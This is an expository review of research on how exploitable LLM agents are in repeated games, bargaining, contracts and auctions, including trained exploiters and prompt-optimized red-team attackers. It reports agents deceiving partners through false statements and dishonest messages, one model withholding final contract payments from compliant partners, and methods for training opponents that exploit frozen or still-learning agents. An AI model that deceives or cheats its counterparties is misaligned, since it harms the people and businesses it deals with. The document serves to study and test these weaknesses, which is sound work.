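Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against random opponents, each with a fixed probability of cooperating, and ran 100 games of 100 rounds for each setting. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time, but it quickly became lenient once opponents cooperated more than about 60 to 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and never reached full cooperation even with one that always cooperated.

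Llama 3 almost always cooperated with an opponent that cooperated every round, and otherwise cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Like GPT-4, it played much as grim trigger would, and a statistical comparison with eight standard strategies also matched it most closely to that rule. Fontana and colleagues describe its behavior as exploitative, but an exploiter should have defected even more often against an opponent that always cooperated. Defecting always earns more against an opponent that ignores what the agent does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator earns 2.7 points a round against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, and a defector earns 4.6.

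The researchers also scored how often each model avoided being the first to defect, retaliated promptly and forgave. No model consistently did all three under any condition. Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to this combination.

Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 stopped cooperating after about five to ten rounds. When its prompt contained the whole history, it then gradually resumed cooperating, and it cooperated fully after round 50. A ten-round test would have missed this return to cooperation. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 kept defecting, so the change probably had more to do with trouble reading a long history than with a forgiving disposition.

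### Later models

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which measure cooperation. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and a range of scripted rules. The other nine, which were more capable, played only the scripted rules. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated after their opponent's last move, across all ten cooperation games and all opponents.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
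|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most of these models rarely cooperated right after a defection, so none of them resembles the earlier models that never retaliated. The two small GPT-5 models are hard to exploit because they hardly ever cooperate, rather than because they retaliate. Llama 3.3's overall cooperation rate was low, but it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, which rewards opponents for defecting.

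Affonso classifies Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 as strict reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders that punish like grim trigger. The numbers don't really support this distinction. A figure near zero in the last column isn't evidence of a grudge, because tit for tat, the classic reciprocator, would score 0%. GPT-4.1 also cooperated less often after a defection than Gemini 3 Pro did, yet Affonso puts it in the more forgiving group. To find a grudge, a tester would have to check whether the agent keeps defecting after the opponent resumes cooperating.

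The last round also complicates the comparison, because some of Gemini 3 Pro's apparent harshness may be endgame play. Agents knew how long each game would last, usually ten rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round ten. An agent that defects only in the last of ten rounds cooperates in 8 of the 9 rounds that follow another round, or about 89%. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds.

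The figures for the more capable models are also imprecise, because each of them played each opponent only once per game.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. When opponents switched strategy partway through a game, the models responded within a few rounds.

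### Seven evolutionary tournaments

In a tournament, an agent plays against many strategies, and its score depends on all of them. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which LLM agents made nearly 32,000 decisions and explained each one. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten scripted strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player met every other player, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase, while those that scored badly lost copies.

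The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. With these payoffs, tit for tat and grim trigger both deter defection when that chance is 10% or 25%, but neither does when it is 75%.

Two tournaments used older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the rest used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the later tournaments kept adding a player that moved at random. The seventh started with 20 players: four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a Bayesian player. The Bayesian player guesses its opponent's strategy and plays the best response to it.

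The table shows how often the newer models cooperated after each outcome, in percent. The first two rows show what tit for tat and grim trigger would do without errors.

| Player and tournament | Both cooperated | Player was cheated | Player defected, opponent cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
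| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, seventh tournament | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, seventh tournament | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, seventh tournament | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the Gemini models as strategically ruthless, the OpenAI models as trusting, and Claude as the most forgiving. The first two descriptions overstate the results. In the longer games, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never broke off established cooperation. It stood out because it nearly always retaliated and was slow to resume cooperating afterward, much like grim trigger. GPT-4o mini also retaliated about 85% of the time in the 10% tournament. The two models' overall cooperation rates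 there were nearly the same, at 85.2% for Gemini and 87.6% for GPT-4o mini, so comparing only those rates would have hidden most of the difference in how they treated defectors.

These rates give a rough idea of whether cheating would have paid. Suppose an opponent defects once against an agent that has been cooperating, and then cooperates for the rest of the game. Let *a* be the agent's chance of cooperating right after being cheated, and *b* its chance of resuming cooperation after each round of punishment. With a probability *d* that the game continues, the opponent gains 2 points and loses on average

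$$\frac{3d(1-a)}{1-d(1-b)}$$

In the seventh tournament, where *d* was 0.9, this comes to about 10.1 points against Gemini, 3.6 against GPT-4o mini and 1.5 against Claude 3 Haiku. A single defection would have produced a net gain only against Claude. GPT-4o mini did not punish nearly half of defections, but when it did punish, it took so long to resume cooperation that the average loss still exceeded the gain. The calculation assumes that the models respond only to the previous round and would treat this opponent as they treated the average one, neither of which is certain.

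The models differed most in the 75% tournament. Gemini cooperated only 2.2% of the time, which makes sense when few rounds are likely to remain. GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7% of the time and disappeared after two phases. It retaliated in five of the roughly six cases where an opponent defected against it and the match continued, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play as pure, unconditional cooperation. Its mistake was to keep opening with cooperation when it would rarely get a chance to retaliate.

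The models' written explanations sometimes help to separate mistakes from preferences. Two other models classified a tenth of the explanations. In this sample, there was only one case in which Gemini mentioned the horizon in the 75% tournament and still cooperated. It had calculated that the match would last about four rounds, when the correct figure was 1.33.

The models were small, and their developers have since replaced them. Each tournament ran only once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the final population mix was due to chance. The models also had to answer C or D, and some of their explanations named the prisoner's dilemma, so the models had identified the game.

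### Why rank depends on the field

The final populations show that a tournament result on its own is weak evidence about a player. Every strategy began with two copies in the first six rows of the table and with four in the last row.

| Tournament | Most copies at the end | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) | 2 | 2 |
| Older models, 25% | Tit for tat (3) | 2 | 2 |
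| Newer models, 10% | Bayesian (7) | 2 | 3 |
| Newer models, 25% | No change | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | Gemini (16) | 16 | 0 |
| Newer models, 10%, random players added | Bayesian and generous tit for tat (4 each) | 3 | 2 |
| Seventh tournament, 10% | Bayesian and Gemini (6 each) | 6 | 3 |

The win-stay, lose-shift strategy repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. It led when it played alongside the older models but gained nothing when the newer models replaced them in otherwise identical conditions. GPT-4o mini finished ahead of Gemini in one 10% tournament and behind it in the other two.

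Changing one entrant can move a strategy from first place to last. Suppose always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat play ten-round matches against each other and against copies of themselves. Always defect wins with 74 points, tit for tat gets 69, and always cooperate gets 60. If grim trigger replaces always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger tie for first with 69 points each, and always defect falls to last with 38. Always defect does worse in the second tournament because no opponent keeps cooperating after it defects.

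Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in any match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It wins tournaments by doing fairly well with many players, so its rank depends on how many of them cooperate.

After his first tournament, Axelrod found that tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th in a field that now included programs that tested whether they could defect without retaliation. A program that defects every other round never triggers tit for two tats. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that program averages 4 points a round and tit for two tats averages 1.5.

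When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament in 2025 with the original program code, tit for tat won again. They then added many newer strategies and found that the original field had especially favored tit for tat. Several less famous entries from the 1980s did well against the more varied field and when players made errors.

The conditional rates also depend on the field, although less obviously. GPT-4o mini cooperated after 15.5% of defections in the ordinary 10% tournament, 23.4% when the researchers kept adding random players, and 47.3% in the seventh tournament. The chance of another round was the same in all three. A tester comparing two agents' forgiveness therefore needs to give them the same opponents and histories.

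### Contracts

Scripted opponents can also be used in settings that look more like business. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) simulates a customer and a caterer carrying out a written supply contract over 11 weeks, alternating between payments and deliveries. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were tested on 180 contracts, with scripted counterparties in the other role. One counterparty, the conditional complier, honors the contract until the other side breaks it. Another, the exploiter, never pays or never delivers, depending on its role.

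When the exploiter broke the contract first, the agents broke it too in 89.5 to 100% of games, but some took longer to react than others. When the customer never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing as the supplier, while Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 11.4 units of profit on average and Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 before they stopped delivering. These losses are more informative than the retaliation rate, which was 100% for all three suppliers.

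A supplier also saves money by not delivering to a customer who has stopped paying, so a high retaliation rate here isn't good evidence of a willingness to punish.

The agents also often broke contracts with partners that had done nothing wrong. Against the conditional complier, they defected first in 16 to 90% of games, depending on the model and role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when playing the customer, typically withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. It earned an average of 366.1 units this way, compared with 343.8 for a scripted customer that honored its contracts. Making the contracts easier to fulfill didn't reduce the defections, but the instructions had a large effect, as later work on prompts also shows.

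Retaliating against cheats and not cheating others are therefore separate traits, and a test that only provokes the agent would not measure the second. In the opening example of the parts trade, this agent would quickly notice a short shipment of motors but might not send the last batch of bearings.

### Apologies after defection

Some researchers impose the provocation directly instead of using a scripted opponent. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, without letting them play it. Each agent decided whether to apologize, saw what the other had decided, and then made one move. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model. In the main experiment of 8,160 games, apologizing carried no penalty.

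The most relevant cases are those in which one agent had defected and the other had cooperated. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologized for defecting and then cooperated in 96% and 99% of cases, respectively. The victims cooperated less often, in 66% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini. Claude Opus 4.8's victims cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% of the time without one. With Mistral Large 3, only 21% of victims cooperated after an apology, and the agent that apologized cooperated only about half the time.

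In a second experiment, an apologizing agent could also take on some of the other agent's penalty points. When GPT-5.5 defected against a cooperator, it offered this compensation in 29 of 30 games, and both agents cooperated in the next round in all 29. Gemini offered it in 8 of 30 games, and both agents cooperated in the next round in all 8. Claude's pairs cooperated less often after compensation (3 of 14 games) than after an apology alone (9 of 16). Mistral always offered compensation, but the other agent cooperated in only 1 of 30 games.

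These comparisons don't show that apologizing or paying caused the cooperation, because the models chose when to do either. The compensation also had no lasting effect, because the game ended after the agents saw the adjusted penalties and made one more move. For the same reason, the experiment shows whether a victim retaliates immediately but not how long it would keep retaliating.

The results still show how much a model's response to defection depends on what happens afterward. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated after 0.4% of defections in Affonso's games, but after 46% here. Affonso's opponents included rules that always defect, and none of the opponents apologized. Here, the opponent was a copy of the same model that had defected once and had usually apologized. The payoffs also differed, so the apology may not be the only reason for the gap. Neither number measures how forgiving the model is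 in general.

### What scripted opponents miss

A match against a scripted opponent tests how an agent responds to a particular provocation. It can reveal that the agent is exploitable, as matches against the constant defector did for Llama 2. Doing well in such a match doesn't rule out exploitability, because a different opponent might expose a weakness the script never tests.

In the tests by Akata and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 retaliated against both the constant defector and the one-time defector, and it lost only 5 points to the constant defector. But it cooperated in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated, and it didn't change its behavior in the last round. An opponent could therefore have cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, earning 82 points instead of 80. The gain is small, but none of the three scripted opponents would have revealed it.

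The contract simulation has a similar gap, because the scripted exploiter broke the contract immediately and gave the agents plenty of time to respond. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the conditional complier more effectively by waiting until it had all the goods before it stopped paying. The conditional complier retaliates reliably, but this last violation came too late to punish. Sajja and Zimmermann didn't test the models against an exploiter that waited like this, so the models' high retaliation rates don't show how well they would handle one. A tester could add that opponent to the script, but would still have to anticipate other weaknesses.

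## Opponents trained to exploit the agent

A tester can find an agent's weaknesses by training an opponent to exploit them. The tester keeps the agent's weights and instructions fixed while the opponent plays many games against it. After each batch of games, a training algorithm makes the opponent more likely to repeat whatever earned it more points. The trained opponent is a learned exploiter, and its payoff shows how much it can gain by exploiting the agent.

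An agent is easier to exploit if it is frozen, so that its strategy stays fixed while the opponent trains. The opponent's moves then have stable consequences, which ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximize a reward) is good at learning. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a small neural network was enough to exploit fixed versions of Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker.

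A learned exploiter gives a lower bound on exploitability. The deviation gain *G* and the exploitation loss *L* assume the most damaging opponent possible, and the exploiter $\hat\tau$ is only one opponent, so

$$G(\sigma)\ \ge\ u_O(\sigma,\hat\tau)-u_O(\sigma,C),\qquad L(\sigma)\ \ge\ v_A-u_A(\sigma,\hat\tau)$$

The agent is at least as exploitable as the exploiter's results show, apart from sampling error. The tester should measure those results in new games, because the exploiter that scored best in training may have been partly lucky.

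If the search finds no exploit, that is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose an agent plays tit for tat, except that a particular ten-move sequence makes it cooperate for the rest of the game. An opponent that moves at random produces that sequence in about one game in 1,024. An opponent that has already learned to cooperate will almost never produce it, so training could run for a long time without finding the weakness.

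### Poker and Go

The method comes from research on two-player games. Poker researchers estimated exploitability with a search method called local best response, which only works for poker. Timbers and colleagues generalized it by using a learning algorithm to find the exploiting strategy, and their exploiter also learned to beat an AlphaZero agent.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The first exploiter was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule that blocked the exploit, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But a second exploiter, trained against the patched version with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, found a different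 weakness. It won 95.7% of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

Both exploiters lose to human amateurs, so they didn't beat KataGo by playing Go well. KataGo had become superhuman through self-play but still had weaknesses that a specialized opponent could find.

### Language models in three social dilemmas

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to LLM agents in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

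The first is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt doesn't name the game, and it labels the moves A and B.

In the second, Split No-Comm, the agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both can see all the values. Each agent states how many of each item it wants, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. Both agents do best over time if each item goes to the agent that values it more, but in any one round an agent gains by claiming everything.

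The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each agent gets a secret rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two then divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange one message each, claim coins, and then see both hands, so any lie is revealed before the next round.

Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play with a standard reinforcement learning method, in which each agent tries to raise its own reward and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. All of the models ended up with the payoffs of greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out more cooperative but became less so during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. Nobody had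 asked for greedy agents, so a company that trains agents separately to maximize profit might also get them by accident.

The researchers then trained an exploiter, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion. The exploiter did poorly for about 50 training steps. After that, its reward rose while the target's fell, on average over three training runs with different random starting points. A single run against GPT-5 nano went the same way, although the exploiter needed about 150 steps to get ahead. In both cases, the exploiter sometimes made false statements about the game that its target accepted.

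Both targets ran with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have helped them detect the false statements. GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about arithmetic and not about whether its partner was lying. Both targets are also much less capable than the best current models.

### Advantage Alignment

To train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method first developed for small neural networks. It changes the number that tells the training algorithm whether to make a move more or less likely. For agent 1's move in round *t*, that number becomes

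$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

The advantage $A^1_t$ is how much better the move worked out for agent 1 than its average result from the same position, and $A^2_t$ is the same quantity for agent 2. The discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. When β is zero, only $A^1_t$ remains, and the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

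The sum is positive if agent 1 has done better than average lately and negative if it has done worse. Training favors moves that help agent 2 when the sum is positive and moves that hurt agent 2 when it is negative. Agent 1 therefore learns to reward agent 2 after a good run and punish it after a bad one.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the previous round went 2 points worse than average for the agent. The agent now retaliates, losing 1 point and making its partner lose 3. The formula gives −1 + 0.9 × (−3) × (0.9 × −2), or 3.86, so the agent becomes more likely to retaliate in that situation. If the previous round had gone 2 points better than average, the result would be −5.86, and training would discourage the same move. Ordinary training would give −1 in both cases, so the agent would never learn to give up points to retaliate.

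The formula doesn't identify who caused the bad run, so an agent that was dealt poor hands could learn to punish an innocent partner. Piche and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each game only with others that had the same random deal, so luck largely cancels out. When they removed this comparison, the average payoff in Trust-and-Split fell from 41.3 to 27.0, about the level of greedy play.

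Blame is harder to assign in larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for more than two agents, which multiplies every other agent's advantage by the same sum. As written, this version pushes an agent cheated by one partner to hurt all its partners, much as a contributor who withholds tokens in a public goods game hurts the whole group.

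### How the trained agents did

The table shows the average points per round for each pairing, with the first agent's points first. The figures come from eight seeds and 256 games per seed, except for the pair of cooperators in Split No-Comm, whose payoff follows from the rules. The greedy agents and cooperators follow fixed scripts in Split No-Comm but are trained models in Trust-and-Split, where the cooperators were trained to maximize the two players' combined reward.

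| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

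An agent that always claims everything guarantees itself an average of 82.5 points in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, which are the games' security values. Against greedy agents, the cooperators scored 14.2 and 10 points below these values, while the Advantage Alignment agents scored only 0.5 and 1.3 points below. Being greedy also didn't help against the Advantage Alignment agents. In Split No-Comm, for example, a greedy partner earned 86.5 points, and a cooperative one earned 102.7.

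When a greedy partner exploited a cooperator in Trust-and-Split, it earned only 0.7 points more than it would have by cooperating, but the cooperator lost 32.4 points. It helps to measure both the gain and the loss, because a tester who looked only at the exploiter's gain would have found almost nothing wrong.

However, the Advantage Alignment agents took advantage of partners that never retaliate, so they weren't purely reciprocal. They earned 134.0 points against scripted cooperators, more than the 127.5 they would have earned by cooperating fully.

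The averages also mix failed training runs with successful ones. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds ended up greedy. If those two earned 27.5 points with their copies, the other six must have averaged about 46.3, which is close to full cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a constant defector. A model told to play tit for tat behaved similarly, but such prompts didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

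### A new learner against the frozen agent

Piche and colleagues also froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new opponents against them, using eight seeds. The opponents ended up cooperating and earned no more than the agents did. Because the same kind of opponent had exploited GPT-OSS-120B, its failure here is better evidence of robustness than most failed attempts at exploitation.

The result still doesn't show that cooperation is the best response, which is how Piche and colleagues describe it. If the learners cooperated in all ten rounds, they missed the small gain from defecting in the last one, which isn't hard to find. The result also can't hold equally for all eight targets if they included the two that had turned greedy, since cooperating with an agent that always claims everything only loses points.

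The new learners used the ordinary training method, so the test provides little evidence about a larger exploiter or one trained to influence how its partner adapts. All the games had two players, and all the successful agents were Qwen 2.5 models. When the researchers applied the same training to Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output.

### Exploiting an agent that is still learning

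A deployed agent may keep learning from its dealings with others, and an opponent can exploit this by choosing its moves partly for their effect on what the agent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi were the first to try it with LLM agents, in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), using two copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B. One copy, the learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, so it could learn how its behavior changed the learner over time.

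Two ordinary learners ended up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and earned 1 point a round each. When a learner played against a shaper instead, the learner earned 0.10 points a round and the shaper earned 3.96. The learner fell well below its security value of 1 because it had learned to keep cooperating with an agent that rarely cooperated. The shaper did about equally well against learners that started out mostly cooperating or mostly defecting. It also won nearly every round of matching pennies, a zero-sum game.

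Unlike an opponent that exploits a frozen agent, the shaper helps create the weakness it exploits. An agent that passes every test before deployment could become exploitable later if its developer trains it on the negotiations it takes part in.

Freezing the weights doesn't fully remove the problem, because a model can also adapt to what it sees within a single game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models against a wide range of prisoner's dilemma strategies until the models could identify an opponent and switch to the best response during play. The researchers then froze one of these models and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen model, as Press and Dyson's results would suggest. When two extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

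Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a small game-playing system against exploiters. In each of six rounds, they froze the system's current learning rule, trained an exploiter against it, and then resumed training the rule against a mixture of opponents that included the exploiters found so far. They weighted the exploiters by how much they reduced the system's payoff, not by how much they gained.

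### Bargaining and auctions

Bargaining gives opponents more ways to exploit an agent than a choice between two moves does. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, presented at a 2026 workshop, pitted LLM agents against rational and adversarial opponents in auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough to calculate the equilibria. The agents conceded too much and were vulnerable to pressure. An agent can depart from equilibrium in games like these without being exploitable, so the results against adversarial opponents are better evidence of exploitability than the distance from equilibrium.

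In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine LLM variants divide items with each other and with simpler strategies. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable, while a rigid, tough strategy exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. An opponent trained to exploit these models should easily find a strategy that simple.

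Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied honesty and credulity in bargaining over groceries such as rice and soap. The seller has a minimum price and the buyer a higher maximum. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and an offer, and they trade at the midpoint of their offers once the buyer offers at least what the seller asks. The researchers measured each side's profit as a share of the gap between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum.

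Five models first bargained with copies of themselves. In theory, when only one side knows the other's limit, that side should do better, but the uninformed side got about 58 to 70% of the gap between their limits. The informed side was willing to deceive but couldn't profit from it, so generosity doesn't explain the result. A judge model scored its honesty at only 1.0 to 1.3 out of 4, where 2 means keeping quiet without misleading anyone.

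Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer or a seller against a fixed, untrained copy, rewarding it only for profit. The trained buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the gap. Sellers trained with two different algorithms raised it by 35% and 47%, and the judge rated their honesty lower than before training.

With the second algorithm, the average price was above the buyer's maximum. The buyer had been earning 63% of the gap and now lost about 3%, when it could have guaranteed itself zero by refusing to trade. Only that 3% counts as exploitation loss, and the rest of the damage was lost profit. The seller trained with this algorithm also gained less than the one trained with the first, 18% of the gap compared with 31%, probably because more of its negotiations failed.

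### Profit-driven red teaming

Training a model's weights is expensive, but a tester can search for better instructions instead. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Profit is the Red Team*, with GPT-5.2 as the attacker. Using only profit as feedback, an automated search wrote variations of the attacker's prompt, tried each against a frozen target, kept the four that earned the most, and repeated the process five times. The researchers then ran the original and optimized attackers for 20 new games each against the same target.

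In the bargaining game, the two players had 40 points of surplus to share and got nothing if they failed to agree. The table shows the average results for six targets.

| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
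| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

Before the search, all six targets got close to an even split and looked about equally safe. Afterward, all six lost points on average, although any of them could have avoided a loss by refusing.

GPT-5.2 was the least exploitable target by the attacker's profit, but it lost more than five times as much as Kimi-K2. The two players' results add up to 40 for each of the other five targets, so all of those games ended in a deal. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26, which implies a deal in only 13 of the 20 games. It lost about 20 points on average in those 13, a worse result than most of the other targets had. Its refusals in the remaining games held down the attacker's average profit.

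The optimized attackers also earned more against every target in the other three games. In an auction where the item was worth 30 points to both bidders, the attacker's average profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 12.2 to 29.15 points, so it won the item for less than a point on average. In a public goods game where each player gained 70 points if their contributions reached 100, the attacker earned the full 70 against GPT-OSS-120B by leaving it to make all the contributions. The ranking of the targets changed from game to game. Kimi-K2 was the least profitable target in the public goods game but the third most profitable in the auction.

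Many of the attackers' messages were dishonest, and the targets often believed them. The results therefore measure gullibility as well as strategy, and a simple program that ignored messages would avoid much of this exploitation. The bargaining games were also played only once, as in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' tests, and a target could protect itself only by refusing a deal. Neither set of results shows whether these agents would punish a cheat they expected to meet again.

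Wang, Politi and colleagues then had each target write itself a few rules based on its worst games. With those rules in its prompt, every target made a profit in the bargaining game against the same attacker. Average profits ranged from 1.55 to 9.30 points, well short of the 20 points in an even split. In early results against newly optimized attackers, most of the hardened targets held up, but a minority needed further rounds of hardening.

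### Whether exploits transfer

An exploiter trained against one agent may do badly against another, even when both share the weakness. The Go exploiter that won over 95% of its games against KataGo won only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It also did poorly against an early version of KataGo. But a Go expert on the research team learned its strategy by studying its games, and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero.

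There is less evidence for LLM agents. Piche and colleagues' exploiters learned a similar deception against GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano, which suggests that the two models share a weakness, but each exploiter had trained against its own target. A direct test would run each exploiter against the other's target. The tough strategy in Smithline and colleagues' experiment worked against models from two companies, so some simple exploits probably transfer between models.

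An exploiter trained against a different model, or against an earlier version of the same agent, is likely to understate the agent's exploitability. After KataGo's developers added examples of the known weakness to its training, the existing exploiter won none of 50 games against a new version that was searching only lightly. The exploiter was then trained further and won 47% of games against that same version, even though KataGo was searching much more deeply.

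### How much searching is enough

How long the exploiter trains can decide the result. If Piche and colleagues had stopped after 100 training steps, they would have concluded that GPT-OSS-120B was exploitable and GPT-5 nano was not. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player game in which researchers trained an exploiter against each of several fixed agents until it stopped improving. The exploiter eventually beat every agent more than half the time, including those whose training had made them harder to exploit.

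A fixed budget can also make progress hard to interpret. In *Beyond Reasoning*, exploiters earned about 1.0 units a round against an early version of the Liar's Poker agent and about 0.25 against later versions. The agent may have become less exploitable, or its remaining weaknesses may have become too hard for a small network to find. Training a larger exploiter for longer against the later versions would help distinguish these explanations.

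For this reason, a tester should report the exploiter's gain at several budgets, not only the final number. The budget also matters in its own right, since few opponents will use thousands of GPU-hours to win slightly better terms on a shipment of bearings. Exploiting LLM agents has taken few resources so far. Each run against GPT-OSS-120B took about 56 hours on a single GPU, and Wang, Politi and colleagues tried at most 60 prompts per target in each game.

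## Games in which agents pay to punish

An agent that stops cooperating with a defector may only be avoiding further losses, so paying to sanction the defector is clearer evidence of punishment. Many tests of costly sanctions add a second stage to each round of a public goods game. In this stage, players see what everyone contributed and can pay to take tokens away from particular players.

In a common version, four players have 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pool pays each player 0.4 tokens. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. If a contributor keeps its tokens in the next round, it gains 0.6 tokens for each one it keeps. If it instead pays 1 token to remove 3 of the free rider's, it immediately loses that token and gets nothing back.

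### The second-order problem

The free rider in this example gains 12 tokens by contributing nothing. Spending five tokens to punish it removes 15 of its tokens, which makes free riding unprofitable. If it then contributes fully in the next round, each of the other three players earns 8 tokens more than before. The table shows one contributor's earnings over the two rounds, depending on who pays for the punishment.

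| Who pays the five tokens | Change in the contributor's payoff |
|---|---|
| The contributor itself | +3 |
| Another contributor | +8 |
| Nobody | 0 |

A player who pays the whole cost of punishing still gains more than it spends, but every contributor would rather someone else paid, which is the second-order problem mentioned earlier.

In larger groups, a lone punisher has less to gain. In the seven-player game described earlier, the punisher must spend six tokens to make free riding unprofitable and gets back only about 4.6 for each round of better behavior, so the target has to behave for at least two rounds before the punisher breaks even. If the group breaks up right after the punishment, the punisher gets nothing back, and only the target's next partners can benefit.

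### How people punish

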